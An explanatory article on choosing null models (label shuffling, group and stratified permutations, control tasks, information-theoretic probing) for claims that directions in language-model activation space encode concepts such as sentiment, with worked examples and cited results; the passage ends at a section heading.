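# Choosing null models for claims about directions in activation space

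## What does a claim about a direction assert, and what does a null model do?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in this field often claim that a particular direction in a network's activation space encodes or controls a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. To support the claim, they repeat the measurement with a random direction or scrambled labels, for example, and report that the real direction does better. The procedure that generates the comparison results is a null model. Different null models rule out different explanations, so a result can beat one of them by a wide margin and still fail to establish the claim in the paper's abstract.

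### Directions, probes and interventions

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The numbers at a given layer are the activations. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) worked with two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which have 896 and 2,048 activations per token. We can treat a list of 896 activations as a point in a space of 896 dimensions. A direction is a unit vector (an arrow of length 1) in that space.

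Suppose a network has three activations, and their mean is (4, 1, 5) on positive film reviews and (1, 1, 1) on negative ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the difference-in-means direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8). A review's projection onto this direction is a single number, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A review with activations (2, 1, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and one with activations (1, 4, −2) has a projection of −1.0. If the direction tracks sentiment, higher projections go with more positive reviews.

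A direction can also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier (often a logistic regression) that learns one weight per activation from labelled examples. The weights, scaled to length 1, are the direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used both methods and three others to look for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open language models.

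AUROC measures how well a direction separates two classes and, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two positive reviews project to 3.6 and 2.0, and two negative ones to −1.0 and 2.5, the positive review scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.7 and above for a direction fitted to separate test prompts from ordinary user conversations, and about 0.5 for random directions at every layer of six models.

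Steering and ablation change the activations while the model runs, whereas projections and probes only read them. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. For example, adding twice (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (2, 1, 3) gives (3.2, 1, 4.6) and raises the projection from 3.6 to 5.6. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For an activation h and a direction v, the result is h − (h·v)v. Ablating the original (2, 1, 3) gives (−0.16, 1, 0.12), whose projection is zero. If the model's outputs change after either intervention, the researcher has learned that the intervention affects them, which no probe could show.

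### Three claims about sentiment

"The model has a sentiment direction" can mean at least three things, and each has its own rival explanation.

The weakest claim is an existence claim, that a linear readout recovers sentiment from the activations better than the null allows. The alternative explanation is that the same analysis would have scored as well on labels unrelated to sentiment. This is a real concern when there are few texts and many activations, because a probe with 896 weights can fit a few hundred random labels perfectly in training, and it can score well on a small test set by chance. It is less of a concern with large datasets. Khan and colleagues trained a probe on all 896 activations of the smaller Qwen model, and it classified 91.70% of 6,347 held-out tweets correctly. With a test set that large, chance typically shifts accuracy by less than one percentage point.

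A specificity claim goes further, holding that the readout or the effect belongs to this direction and this concept. It has three rival explanations: any disturbance of the same size would do the same, any direction built by the same recipe would, or the direction follows some property correlated with sentiment. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, ablated a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant feeling in the model Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 87.61% to 50.46%, about chance, while ablating three random directions lowered it by 0.08 points on average. That rules out the first explanation for random directions of the kind tested, but it doesn't address correlated properties. Khan and colleagues faced that problem when they removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions (joy, anger and so on). This hurt sentiment classification of tweets more than removing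 random spaces did, even after they matched the size of the change. But the emotion space also contained between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction, by squared length, against roughly 1% or less for a random space. The damage may therefore have come from removing part of the sentiment direction, so they decline to conclude that the mechanism is an emotional one.

The strongest claim is uniqueness, that no substantially different direction does the same job as well. The rival hypothesis is that another direction does. Tigges and colleagues compared the directions from their five recipes in the first layer of GPT-2 small by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They found values from 0.73 to 0.99 and concluded that all five were noisy approximations of one direction. This is decent evidence that the recipes agree, but weaker evidence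 of uniqueness, since all five were applied to the same set of adjectives. Tigges and colleagues also raise the possibility that they had found only the main component shared by several directions used for different sentiment tasks.

Testing random vectors cannot rule out that some other direction works as well as the one claimed. If a thousand random directions fail, that shows that a typical direction fails, but a direction that worked as well would not be typical. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that steering with directions from contrasting prompts shifted behaviour by 0.124 on its scale, while three kinds of control direction stayed near zero. It describes the effect as specific to the learned direction, but adds that this does not make the direction the unique representation of the behaviour.

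### What a null model keeps and what it destroys

Listing what a null model keeps and what it destroys is the easiest way to see what it can rule out. Label shuffling, for example, permutes the "positive" and "negative" labels among the reviews and reruns the whole analysis. It keeps the texts, the activations, the number of positive labels and the flexibility of the probe, but destroys the pairing between each text and its label. If the real labels give a much higher score than the shuffled ones, the probe's flexibility cannot explain the difference, because the shuffled runs used an equally flexible probe.

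Only something the null destroys can explain a gap between the real result and the null results. Shuffling the labels destroys their link to sentiment, but also their link to everything correlated with sentiment. If the positive reviews are longer, a probe for length will beat the shuffled labels by a wide margin.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, an article on null models in brain research, recommends null samples that match the data on every feature already known to matter and are otherwise as random as possible. It calls a null that leaves out the known features a strawman. A new hypothesis almost always beats a strawman because it gets credit for what everyone already knew. In interpretability, an example would be a null that ignores the fact that activations vary far more along some axes than others.

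Two recent papers compare nulls of different strictness. *SteerCheck* (2026) lists what each of its comparison directions preserves. An isotropic random direction, drawn without regard to how the activations are distributed, preserves only the scale. A sign-randomized direction, made by randomly flipping which text in each contrast pair counts as positive, also preserves the pairs, the geometry of the activations and the method of estimation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares random directions that follow the spread of the activations with directions refitted to shuffled labels, and reports that the shuffled-label null was stricter and was the one that discriminated. A null can also preserve too much, because a real effect will look ordinary beside a null that retains part of the relation being tested.

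### From null draws to a p-value

A null model yields many comparison results, and the p-value sums up where the real one falls among them. Let B be the number of null draws. Then

p = (1 + number of null draws at least as extreme as the real result) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real result. If the null is true, the real result is interchangeable with the B null results, so it is equally likely to hold any of the B + 1 ranks. The chance that it ranks in the top k is therefore k/(B + 1). If b null results are at or above it, its rank is b + 1, and setting k = b + 1 gives the formula.

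Leaving the 1 out makes the test reject too often, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the uncorrected version gives a false positive in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. The uncorrected p-value can also be exactly zero. In their genetics example, with 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, none of which differs between the groups, about 30 genes get p = 0. No later correction can remove these false positives, because multiplying zero by anything still gives zero.

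*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that the test is valid for any number of draws, but that with B draws the smallest p it can return is 1/(B + 1). That is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100, so a reported p of 0.0099 usually means that someone ran 100 draws and none reached the real value. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a study of networks that process brain recordings, the real AUROC on one task was 0.793, while 100 label shuffles averaged 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The real value is 29 standard deviations above the null mean, but p is still 0.0099. Two other tasks in the study got the same p. Readers who want to know how large an effect is need the null mean and spread as well as the p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true, not the probability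 that the null is true.

### Every draw repeats the whole analysis

The ranking argument works only if the real and null results come from the same procedure. Suppose a researcher reduces the activations to 200 dimensions, tunes the probe and picks the best layer, all with the real labels, and shuffles the labels only for the final refit. The real result then has several chances to score well by chance, while each null result has only one. The brain-recording study just mentioned avoids this for its headline task by refitting the dimension reduction, the scaling and the probe on every shuffle.

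For directions, multiple testing most often matters when researchers choose a layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which carries the concept, and a researcher tests each at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. The true chance is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

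The null model can account for choosing the best layer by repeating that choice. Each null run shuffles the labels once, refits the probe at all 32 layers with that shuffle, and keeps only the highest score. The test then compares the real highest score with those from B null runs. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between them, so it doesn't have to be estimated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) develops this correction for a related problem, measuring how similar two networks are by their best-matching pair of layers. In its simulations with pure noise, the best match improved with more layers. Calibrating the maximum removed this inflation, but calibrating each pair of layers separately did not. The paper also recalibrates published evidence that more capable models converge on a common representation. After calibration,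 the correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure based on which examples are near neighbours. The calibration also corrects for network width, so selection over layers accounts for only part of the fall.

A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, is the cruder alternative, and it needs many more draws because the number of draws limits how small p can be. For 32 layers the threshold becomes 0.05/32, about 0.0016, which takes at least 639 draws per layer to reach. With 100 draws per layer, no result can reach it, however strong. The null of maxima needs only 19 draws to reach 0.05, though more draws give a more stable p-value.

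Researchers can also choose the layer on data other than the test data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much this changes the results. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, choosing the layer on validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36, the apparent advantage of a middle layer over the output became a deficit. Khan and colleagues chose their layers by how well the layers separated emotions, without using sentiment labels. This precaution takes little effort and keeps the bias from choosing the layer out of the later sentiment tests.

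### The dead salmon, and what a correction cannot repair

A well-known warning about uncorrected tests comes from a brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels (small volumes of the image) for a response to the photographs. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, 16 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Noise alone would produce about eight on average, and routine smoothing makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. With either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

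Bennett, Baird and colleagues warn in the later journal version of the salmon study that correcting for multiple comparisons leaves other statistical problems unsolved, though the study is sometimes cited as if correction were its whole lesson. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which uses "dead salmons" to mean artefacts such as sentiment "found" in a language model with random weights, draws a distinction that is useful for claims about directions. One kind of failure is estimation error, where the number is off because of a small sample, an unlucky seed or too many uncorrected tests. Another is measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. For example, the paper describes researchers who show that a concept is linearly decodable and report that the network computes it.

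More data and a proper correction reduce estimation error, but they don't fix a mismatch, and more data can even make a mismatched claim look better supported. As the sample grows, a probe that really tracks review length will beat its null by more standard deviations, and the result will replicate. In the brain-recording networks, the largest remaining advantage of a middle layer over the output was 0.202 after *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* moved the choice of layer to validation data. An untrained copy of the same network followed the same curve. The advantage was real, but it came from the architecture, which no correction for the number of layers could have revealed.

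## What does shuffling the labels rule out?

Label shuffling is the usual test of an existence claim. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. Its null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable given the activations, meaning that every assignment of the same set of labels is equally likely. For example, two positive and two negative labels can be assigned to four reviews in six ways, so under the null each assignment has probability 1/6, whatever the activations are. If the activations carry any information about the labels, some assignments are more likely than others and the null is false.

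Each null run repeats the whole analysis on permuted labels, from refitting the probe to scoring it on held-out examples. Alve (2026) proves in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* that this procedure keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. Some researchers permute only the training labels and score each refitted probe against the real test labels, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is also valid, and it tests whether the training labels are exchangeable.

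If we keep the fitted probe and permute only the test labels, we test whether that particular probe beats chance, whereas refitting on permuted labels tests whether the procedure could have learned anything. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) draws this distinction for classifiers in general, and it also matters for directions. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports a direction that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the researchers kept the roles' projections and permuted the labels. It was weaker when they rebuilt the direction from permuted labels, because the rebuilt directions had also been fitted to the roles they were tested on.

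The split into training and test folds can also depend on the labels, since researchers often balance the classes across folds. Alve at first kept the folds from the real labelling, and the null AUROC averaged 0.471. A null centred below chance makes the real result look better than it is. The average rose to about 0.5 once Alve generated new folds for each permutation.

Rejecting the null supports only the claim that some direction in activation space predicts the labels better than chance. It does not establish which property of the examples the probe picks up, or whether the model uses that property.

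### Why the score must come from held-out data

With 100 examples of 4,096 activations each, a linear probe fits the labels perfectly if its weight vector w and offset b satisfy w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i, where yᵢ is +1 or −1. This gives 100 equations in 4,097 unknowns. If the points are in general position (none lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others), the equations have a solution for any choice of labels, so all 2^100 labellings are linearly separable.

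Training accuracy is then 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle. Every shuffle ties with the real result, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. More data helps only slowly. With 8,194 examples in general position, twice the number of unknowns, a hyperplane can still separate exactly half of all labellings. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem if the held-out examples really are new, because memorising random labels doesn't help with new examples.

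### Shuffling groups instead of examples

Suppose a researcher writes ten templates, five for each class, and generates 100 prompts from each, for a total of 1,000. Prompts from the same template share a label and have similar activations, so the null should vary only which five templates are positive. There are 252 ways to choose five templates from ten, so the null has 252 possible labelings, however many prompts the templates produce.

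Shuffling the 1,000 labels individually makes the null far too narrow. Suppose a test set has two templates of each class, and a probe unrelated to the concept gives each template its own narrow range of scores. The AUROC then depends only on the order of the four templates. The six possible arrangements give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so this probe gets a perfect score one time in six. These values have a standard deviation of 0.32. Shuffling the 400 test labels individually gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a perfect score appears to be 17 standard deviations above chance.

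Group-level shuffling also exposes leaks between the training and test sets. If both sets contain prompts from the same template, the probe can learn that template's label in training and repeat it at test time, even when the label is random. The null scores then rise well above chance. Example-level shuffling hides the leak because it gives prompts from the same template different labels.

The small number of assignments limits the p-value. Swapping the two classes throughout and refitting gives the same AUROC, so the real assignment always ties with its swapped version. With ten templates, p can't fall below 2/252, or 0.008. With six templates, three of each class, the limit is 2/20, or 0.1, so no result can reach 0.05.

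Alve's simulations show how much the choice of unit to shuffle matters. Each simulated participant had 8 to 30 similar recordings and a single label, with no real relation between the two. A test that treated the recordings as independent rejected the null in 70% to 80% of runs at a nominal 5% level, and adding participants didn't help. Permuting labels among participants lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 10%, with intervals that included 5%. The average AUROC was close to 0.5 in all cases, so it didn't reveal the problem. Permuting among participants has less power in small samples, detecting the larger of two simulated effects in 25% of runs with 20 participants and 93% with 80. A researcher with ten templates is therefore likely to gain much more from writing new templates than from generating more prompts from the same ten.

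*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, the brain-recording study from the previous section, uses the right unit. One of its tasks is to separate 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 29 healthy controls. For this task, it averages each person's recordings into one vector and shuffles the diagnoses among people. The AUROC was 0.860 with the real diagnoses and averaged 0.507 over 100 shuffles, with a standard deviation of 0.114, giving p = 0.0099. The null was far narrower in the study's seizure task. Each patient in that task contributed segments with and without seizures, so it made sense to shuffle segments within patients.

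The wider null matters for another of the study's tasks, telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. The AUROC was 0.670, and the null had a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106, giving p = 0.099. If the null had been as narrow as the one for seizures, 0.670 would have looked overwhelmingly significant.

According to the study, even a successful test doesn't rule out every form of leakage or confounding, or show that the network beats other methods. In the main analysis of the Alzheimer's task, which scores short segments instead of people, hand-built signal features reached an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.828 for the network.

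Sometimes the labels vary within a group but the examples are still related. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, fitted a readout to language-model activations on 144 prompts from 18 scenarios. The four labels describe how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. For each of 1,000 null runs, they drew one relabelling per scenario, applied it to all of that scenario's prompts, and refitted the readout. A relabelling might, for example, turn every "Favors" in a scenario into "Challenges". This keeps the pattern of shared labels within a scenario but destroys the labels' common meaning across scenarios. On 98 separate prompts, the readout fitted with the real labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.654 to 0.659, above the null in all three models.

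### Shuffling within strata

A restricted shuffle permutes labels only among examples that share some known feature. If positive reviews tend to be longer, we can sort the reviews into bins by length and shuffle within each bin. The shuffled labels keep their relation to length, which a probe can still learn. The null AUROC will be above 0.5, at roughly the level achievable from length alone, and the real probe has to beat that. The null hypothesis is now that labels are exchangeable among reviews of similar length. Sign-randomized directions apply the same idea to contrast pairs, treating each pair as its own bin.

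*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a restricted shuffle to study when a small language model, Pythia-160M, learns categories of words. The probe predicts a token's category from the token's vector of output weights. To check whether the probe is only separating, say, common short words from rare long ones, the researchers shuffle category labels among tokens matched on frequency, length, vector size and type of characters. Because they run only 20 shuffles per category, they treat the analysis as a check for confounds.

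When an analysis matches groups on a variable, its null should shuffle the labels only within the matched blocks. In Alve's study of depression and physical activity, patients had recorded an average of 17.1 days and controls 22.7. Matching on recording length gave an AUROC of 0.890. Alve had not finished the shuffles within matched blocks, and so reports the 0.890 without a p-value rather than using the one from the unmatched analysis.

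### Position in a chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) combine a restricted shuffle with a different kind of control. They had two language models reason step by step (a chain of thought) through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activations at each token of the reasoning. They then copied each saved state into a second run, where they told the model to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Then they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state alone.

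Early states in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore decode a state's position and predict the success rate there, without detecting whether that particular state holds the answer. The first control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, separately within each cross-validation fold. This preserves the success rate at each position but randomizes which questions' states are labeled as successes. The second control gives each position one random label, which all states at that position share. It adapts the control task, which gives each word type one random label. For both controls, selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's.

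| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, labels shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| AUROC, one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity, labels shuffled within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |
| Selectivity, one random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |

The within-position shuffle answers the original worry better. A probe can reach about 0.55 using the success rate at each position, so the trend along the chain accounts for little of the 0.836. The other control measures how well a probe can exploit position when position fully determines the label. That probe reaches about 0.6, so the states do carry information about position, but not enough to match the real probe. This control would be less convincing on its own, because a random label for each position is harder to learn than a smooth decline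 from early to late positions.

Selectivity within positions was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but sometimes only slightly. On a task about causal judgement, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042, which is very weak evidence.

Neither control holds question difficulty fixed, and some questions probably have many more recovering states than others. A probe that recognised easy questions would beat the within-position shuffle, because that shuffle randomises which questions succeed. Shuffling labels within each question would address this, but would break the relation between labels and position. No shuffle can preserve both exactly, because each question has only one state at each position, which leaves nothing to permute.

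### When a surface feature travels with the label

Suppose that every positive example in a dataset ends with an exclamation mark and no negative example does. One researcher believes that the probe detects sentiment, and another believes that it detects punctuation. Both have the same activations and labels, so an unrestricted shuffle gives them the same null distribution and p-value, and running more shuffles won't distinguish their claims. A restricted shuffle that permutes labels within strata defined by punctuation won't either, because each stratum contains only one label, so permuting changes nothing and p is 1. If the feature and the label overlap only partly, a restricted shuffle can separate them, but only for features that the researcher has thought to measure.

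In the brain-recording study, probes predicted which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000 for all five networks, while the averages with shuffled labels were between 0.488 and 0.506. But the datasets differ in equipment, preprocessing, population and diagnoses, and shuffling the labels can't show which of these differences the probes rely on.

When the inputs are text, a classifier that never sees the model's activations can show how well the wording alone predicts the labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.6% for shuffled labels. A classifier using only weighted word counts from the same descriptions reached 54.6%. The words alone were therefore enough to gain 44 of the 53 points by which the probe beat the shuffled labels.

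Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, draw a stronger conclusion from shuffled labels than the test can support. Their probes for telling correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions had a mean AUROC of 0.775 across four models, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488. They took this to confirm that the signal came from correctness and not from "spurious activation structure". But the wrong answers were the exams' own distractors (options meant to look plausible), and a probe that picked up any other regularity separating distractors from correct answers would also have outperformed the shuffled-label probes.

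Their transfer tests are more informative than the shuffle. Without retraining, the same probes lost 0.12 AUROC on a second collection of exam questions and 0.21 on a third, where they scored between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting questions from the third collection in the format of the first made no difference. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on how each collection is built as well as on medical content. This conclusion is better justified than the one they draw from the shuffle.

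The more reliable remedy is to build the examples so that their surface features don't predict the label. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires this before probes are used to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Someone who sees only the text of a question should do no better than chance at guessing whether it belongs to the suspect set or the reference set. Splitting a single pool at random before training, and adding only one half to the training data, guarantees this. Taking the reference questions from after the model's training cutoff does not guarantee it, because topics and vocabulary change over time, and a probe can separate the two sets even if the model has memorised neither.

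## What does a control task measure that shuffled labels do not?

A probe trained on thousands of examples of "the" labelled "determiner" can label the next "the" correctly without detecting any grammar in the activations. It only has to identify the word and memorise its label. Shuffling labels token by token breaks the link between a word and its usual label, so it doesn't measure how well a probe can do this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a null that assigns each word a random label and uses that label every time the word appears.

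### One random tag per word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences with 45 tags. To build the control task, they list the word types (the distinct words) and draw a random tag for each, using the tag frequencies of the real data. They then give every token the tag drawn for its type, in the training and test sentences alike. For the sentence "the guard saw the dog guard the gate", the result might look like this:

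| Word | Real tag | Control task | Shuffled token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun | noun |
| guard | noun | adjective | determiner |
| saw | past-tense verb | determiner | determiner |
| the | determiner | noun | base-form verb |
| dog | noun | noun | noun |
| guard | base-form verb | adjective | noun |
| the | determiner | noun | past-tense verb |
| gate | noun | preposition | determiner |

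In the control task, "the" is tagged as a noun in every sentence, and "guard" has the same tag in both of its roles, so context doesn't help predict the tag. A probe that can identify a word and has memorised its tag will also be right on new sentences. Its maximum accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest. When labels are shuffled token by token, even a probe that can memorise a great deal stays at chance on new sentences.

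A control task closely resembles the group-level shuffle described earlier, with word types as the groups, except that the same groups deliberately appear in both training and test data. In an ordinary group shuffle, a null score well above chance means there is a leak, but in a control task the height of that score is the intended measurement.

### What the ELMo probes scored

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that produce a vector for each word in context. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer, in percent:

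| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the linear probe and the larger hidden-layer probe are almost equally accurate. On the control task, the hidden-layer probe scores more than 21 points higher, so its tiny gain on the real tags may come from extra capacity. Forcing the information through 10 numbers (the last two rows) barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and made both probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, slightly lowered the hidden-layer probe's selectivity.

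The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In its control version, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word, chosen at random for each type. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 and 82.4, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, which its table lists as the figure with dropout.) Hewitt and Liang don't conclude that the hidden layer is useless here. Some information about sentence structure may be present in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract.

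Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2) than on the second (96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can rely more on word identity in the first layer, because that layer is closer to the input and word identity is easier to read there.

All of these numbers concern the probe's capacity to memorise. The network can't have learned the control tags, because they were drawn after it was trained. A high control score means that a probe could have reached its accuracy on the real task by memorising words, but doesn't show that it did. A low score doesn't establish that the network has learned grammar. If nouns already lie close together in activation space, a probe too weak to store 45 arbitrary groups of words can still separate the nouns by their identity. A selectivity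 of 26.0 therefore doesn't mean that 26 points of the probe's accuracy come from grammar.

### The perfect memoriser and the word-only baseline

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the ideal solution to a control task has no learned parameters. It looks up the tag a word had in training and guesses the most frequent tag for any new word. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours bad memorisers, which they question because knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. They also object that a control task removes ambiguity by giving each word only one tag, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

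Their alternative changes the activations and leaves the labels alone. Let T be the tag and R the activations. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the tag, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activations. A control function c replaces each activation vector with something that carries less information, in their case a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. The gain is

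gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

the number of bits that the activations add to the word alone. They estimate each term from the loss of a trained probe. That loss can only overestimate the true value, so they recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex.

For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits. Word vectors from the fastText library reduced this to 0.39 and the language model BERT to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original entropy. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, though the true gain can't be negative, because the word can in principle be recovered from its activations. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning that recovery from limited data. Their criterion therefore also depends on what a probe manages to learn, which they had hoped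 to avoid.

They further argue that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. They conclude that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information, but leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

For claims about directions, that last concession seems more important than the advice to use the strongest probe. An existence claim is that a property can be read *linearly*, so a deep probe would test a different claim. The control function does work well for these claims. A researcher who suspects that a "sentiment direction" only responds to words like "awful" can compare it with a readout from context-free word vectors, a comparison that neither shuffled labels nor a control task provides.

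### Counting the cost in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure of ease the same year. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for 0.99.

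Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the code length has to account for it. In the easier version to implement, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits each. Both then train identical probes on these labels and use them to transmit the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with larger and larger blocks until all the labels have been sent. A regularity that a probe can learn from a few examples saves bits early on, whereas arbitrary tags save nothing until the individual words have appeared, so labels that must be memorised need many bits for longer.

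Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layers 1 and 2, the real and control accuracies are less than 8 points apart, but the code for the control tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real tags. A second way to estimate code length, which prunes unneeded units from the probe, gave similar results. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

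At layer 0 the control task has higher accuracy but also a longer code. Voita and Titov say that accuracy gives the wrong answer here in 8 of 10 probe settings, whereas code length gives the right one in all 10. "Wrong" seems too harsh, because the control task does have a higher maximum accuracy. Without context, a probe can't determine whether "guard" is a noun or a verb, but it can predict the word's control tag with certainty. Accuracy measures only how much a probe can eventually get right, while code length also includes the effort needed to get there.

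The two measures also rank the layers differently. For the real tags, code length is shorter at layer 1, at 96 kilobits against 115 for layer 2. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 with this probe as well, at 7.9 points against 5.6 for layer 1. Hewitt and Liang's reversal therefore reflects how hard it is to memorise words from each layer, and shouldn't be taken to show which layer represents parts of speech better.

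### Are the criteria interchangeable?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent. They measure both as differences in a probe's loss. Write C for the control label and I(T; R) for the information that the activations carry about the tag, which is H(T) − H(T | R). Then

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) − I(C; R) + [H(C) − H(T)] + (difference in the two probes' errors).

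The bracket is close to zero when the control labels have the same frequencies as the real ones. Zhu and Rudzicz also treat I(C; R) as a constant, because they assume the control labels are independent of the activations. This leaves I(T; R) plus an error term much like the one in Pimentel and colleagues' estimate.

But the derivation assumes independence, which holds for labels shuffled token by token and not for the control tasks Hewitt and Liang proposed. A control label is a function of the word, and the word can usually be recovered from the activations, so I(C; R) can be as large as H(C), its maximum. With perfect probes and matching label frequencies, the difference in loss would then be −H(T | R), which can't be positive whatever the network has learned.

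The experiments don't settle the matter. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this agreement as high because it is comparable to the correlation between the accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations that low mainly suggest that all of these rankings are noisy. Someone choosing between two probes could easily get different answers from the two criteria.

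### Control accuracy depends on the network too

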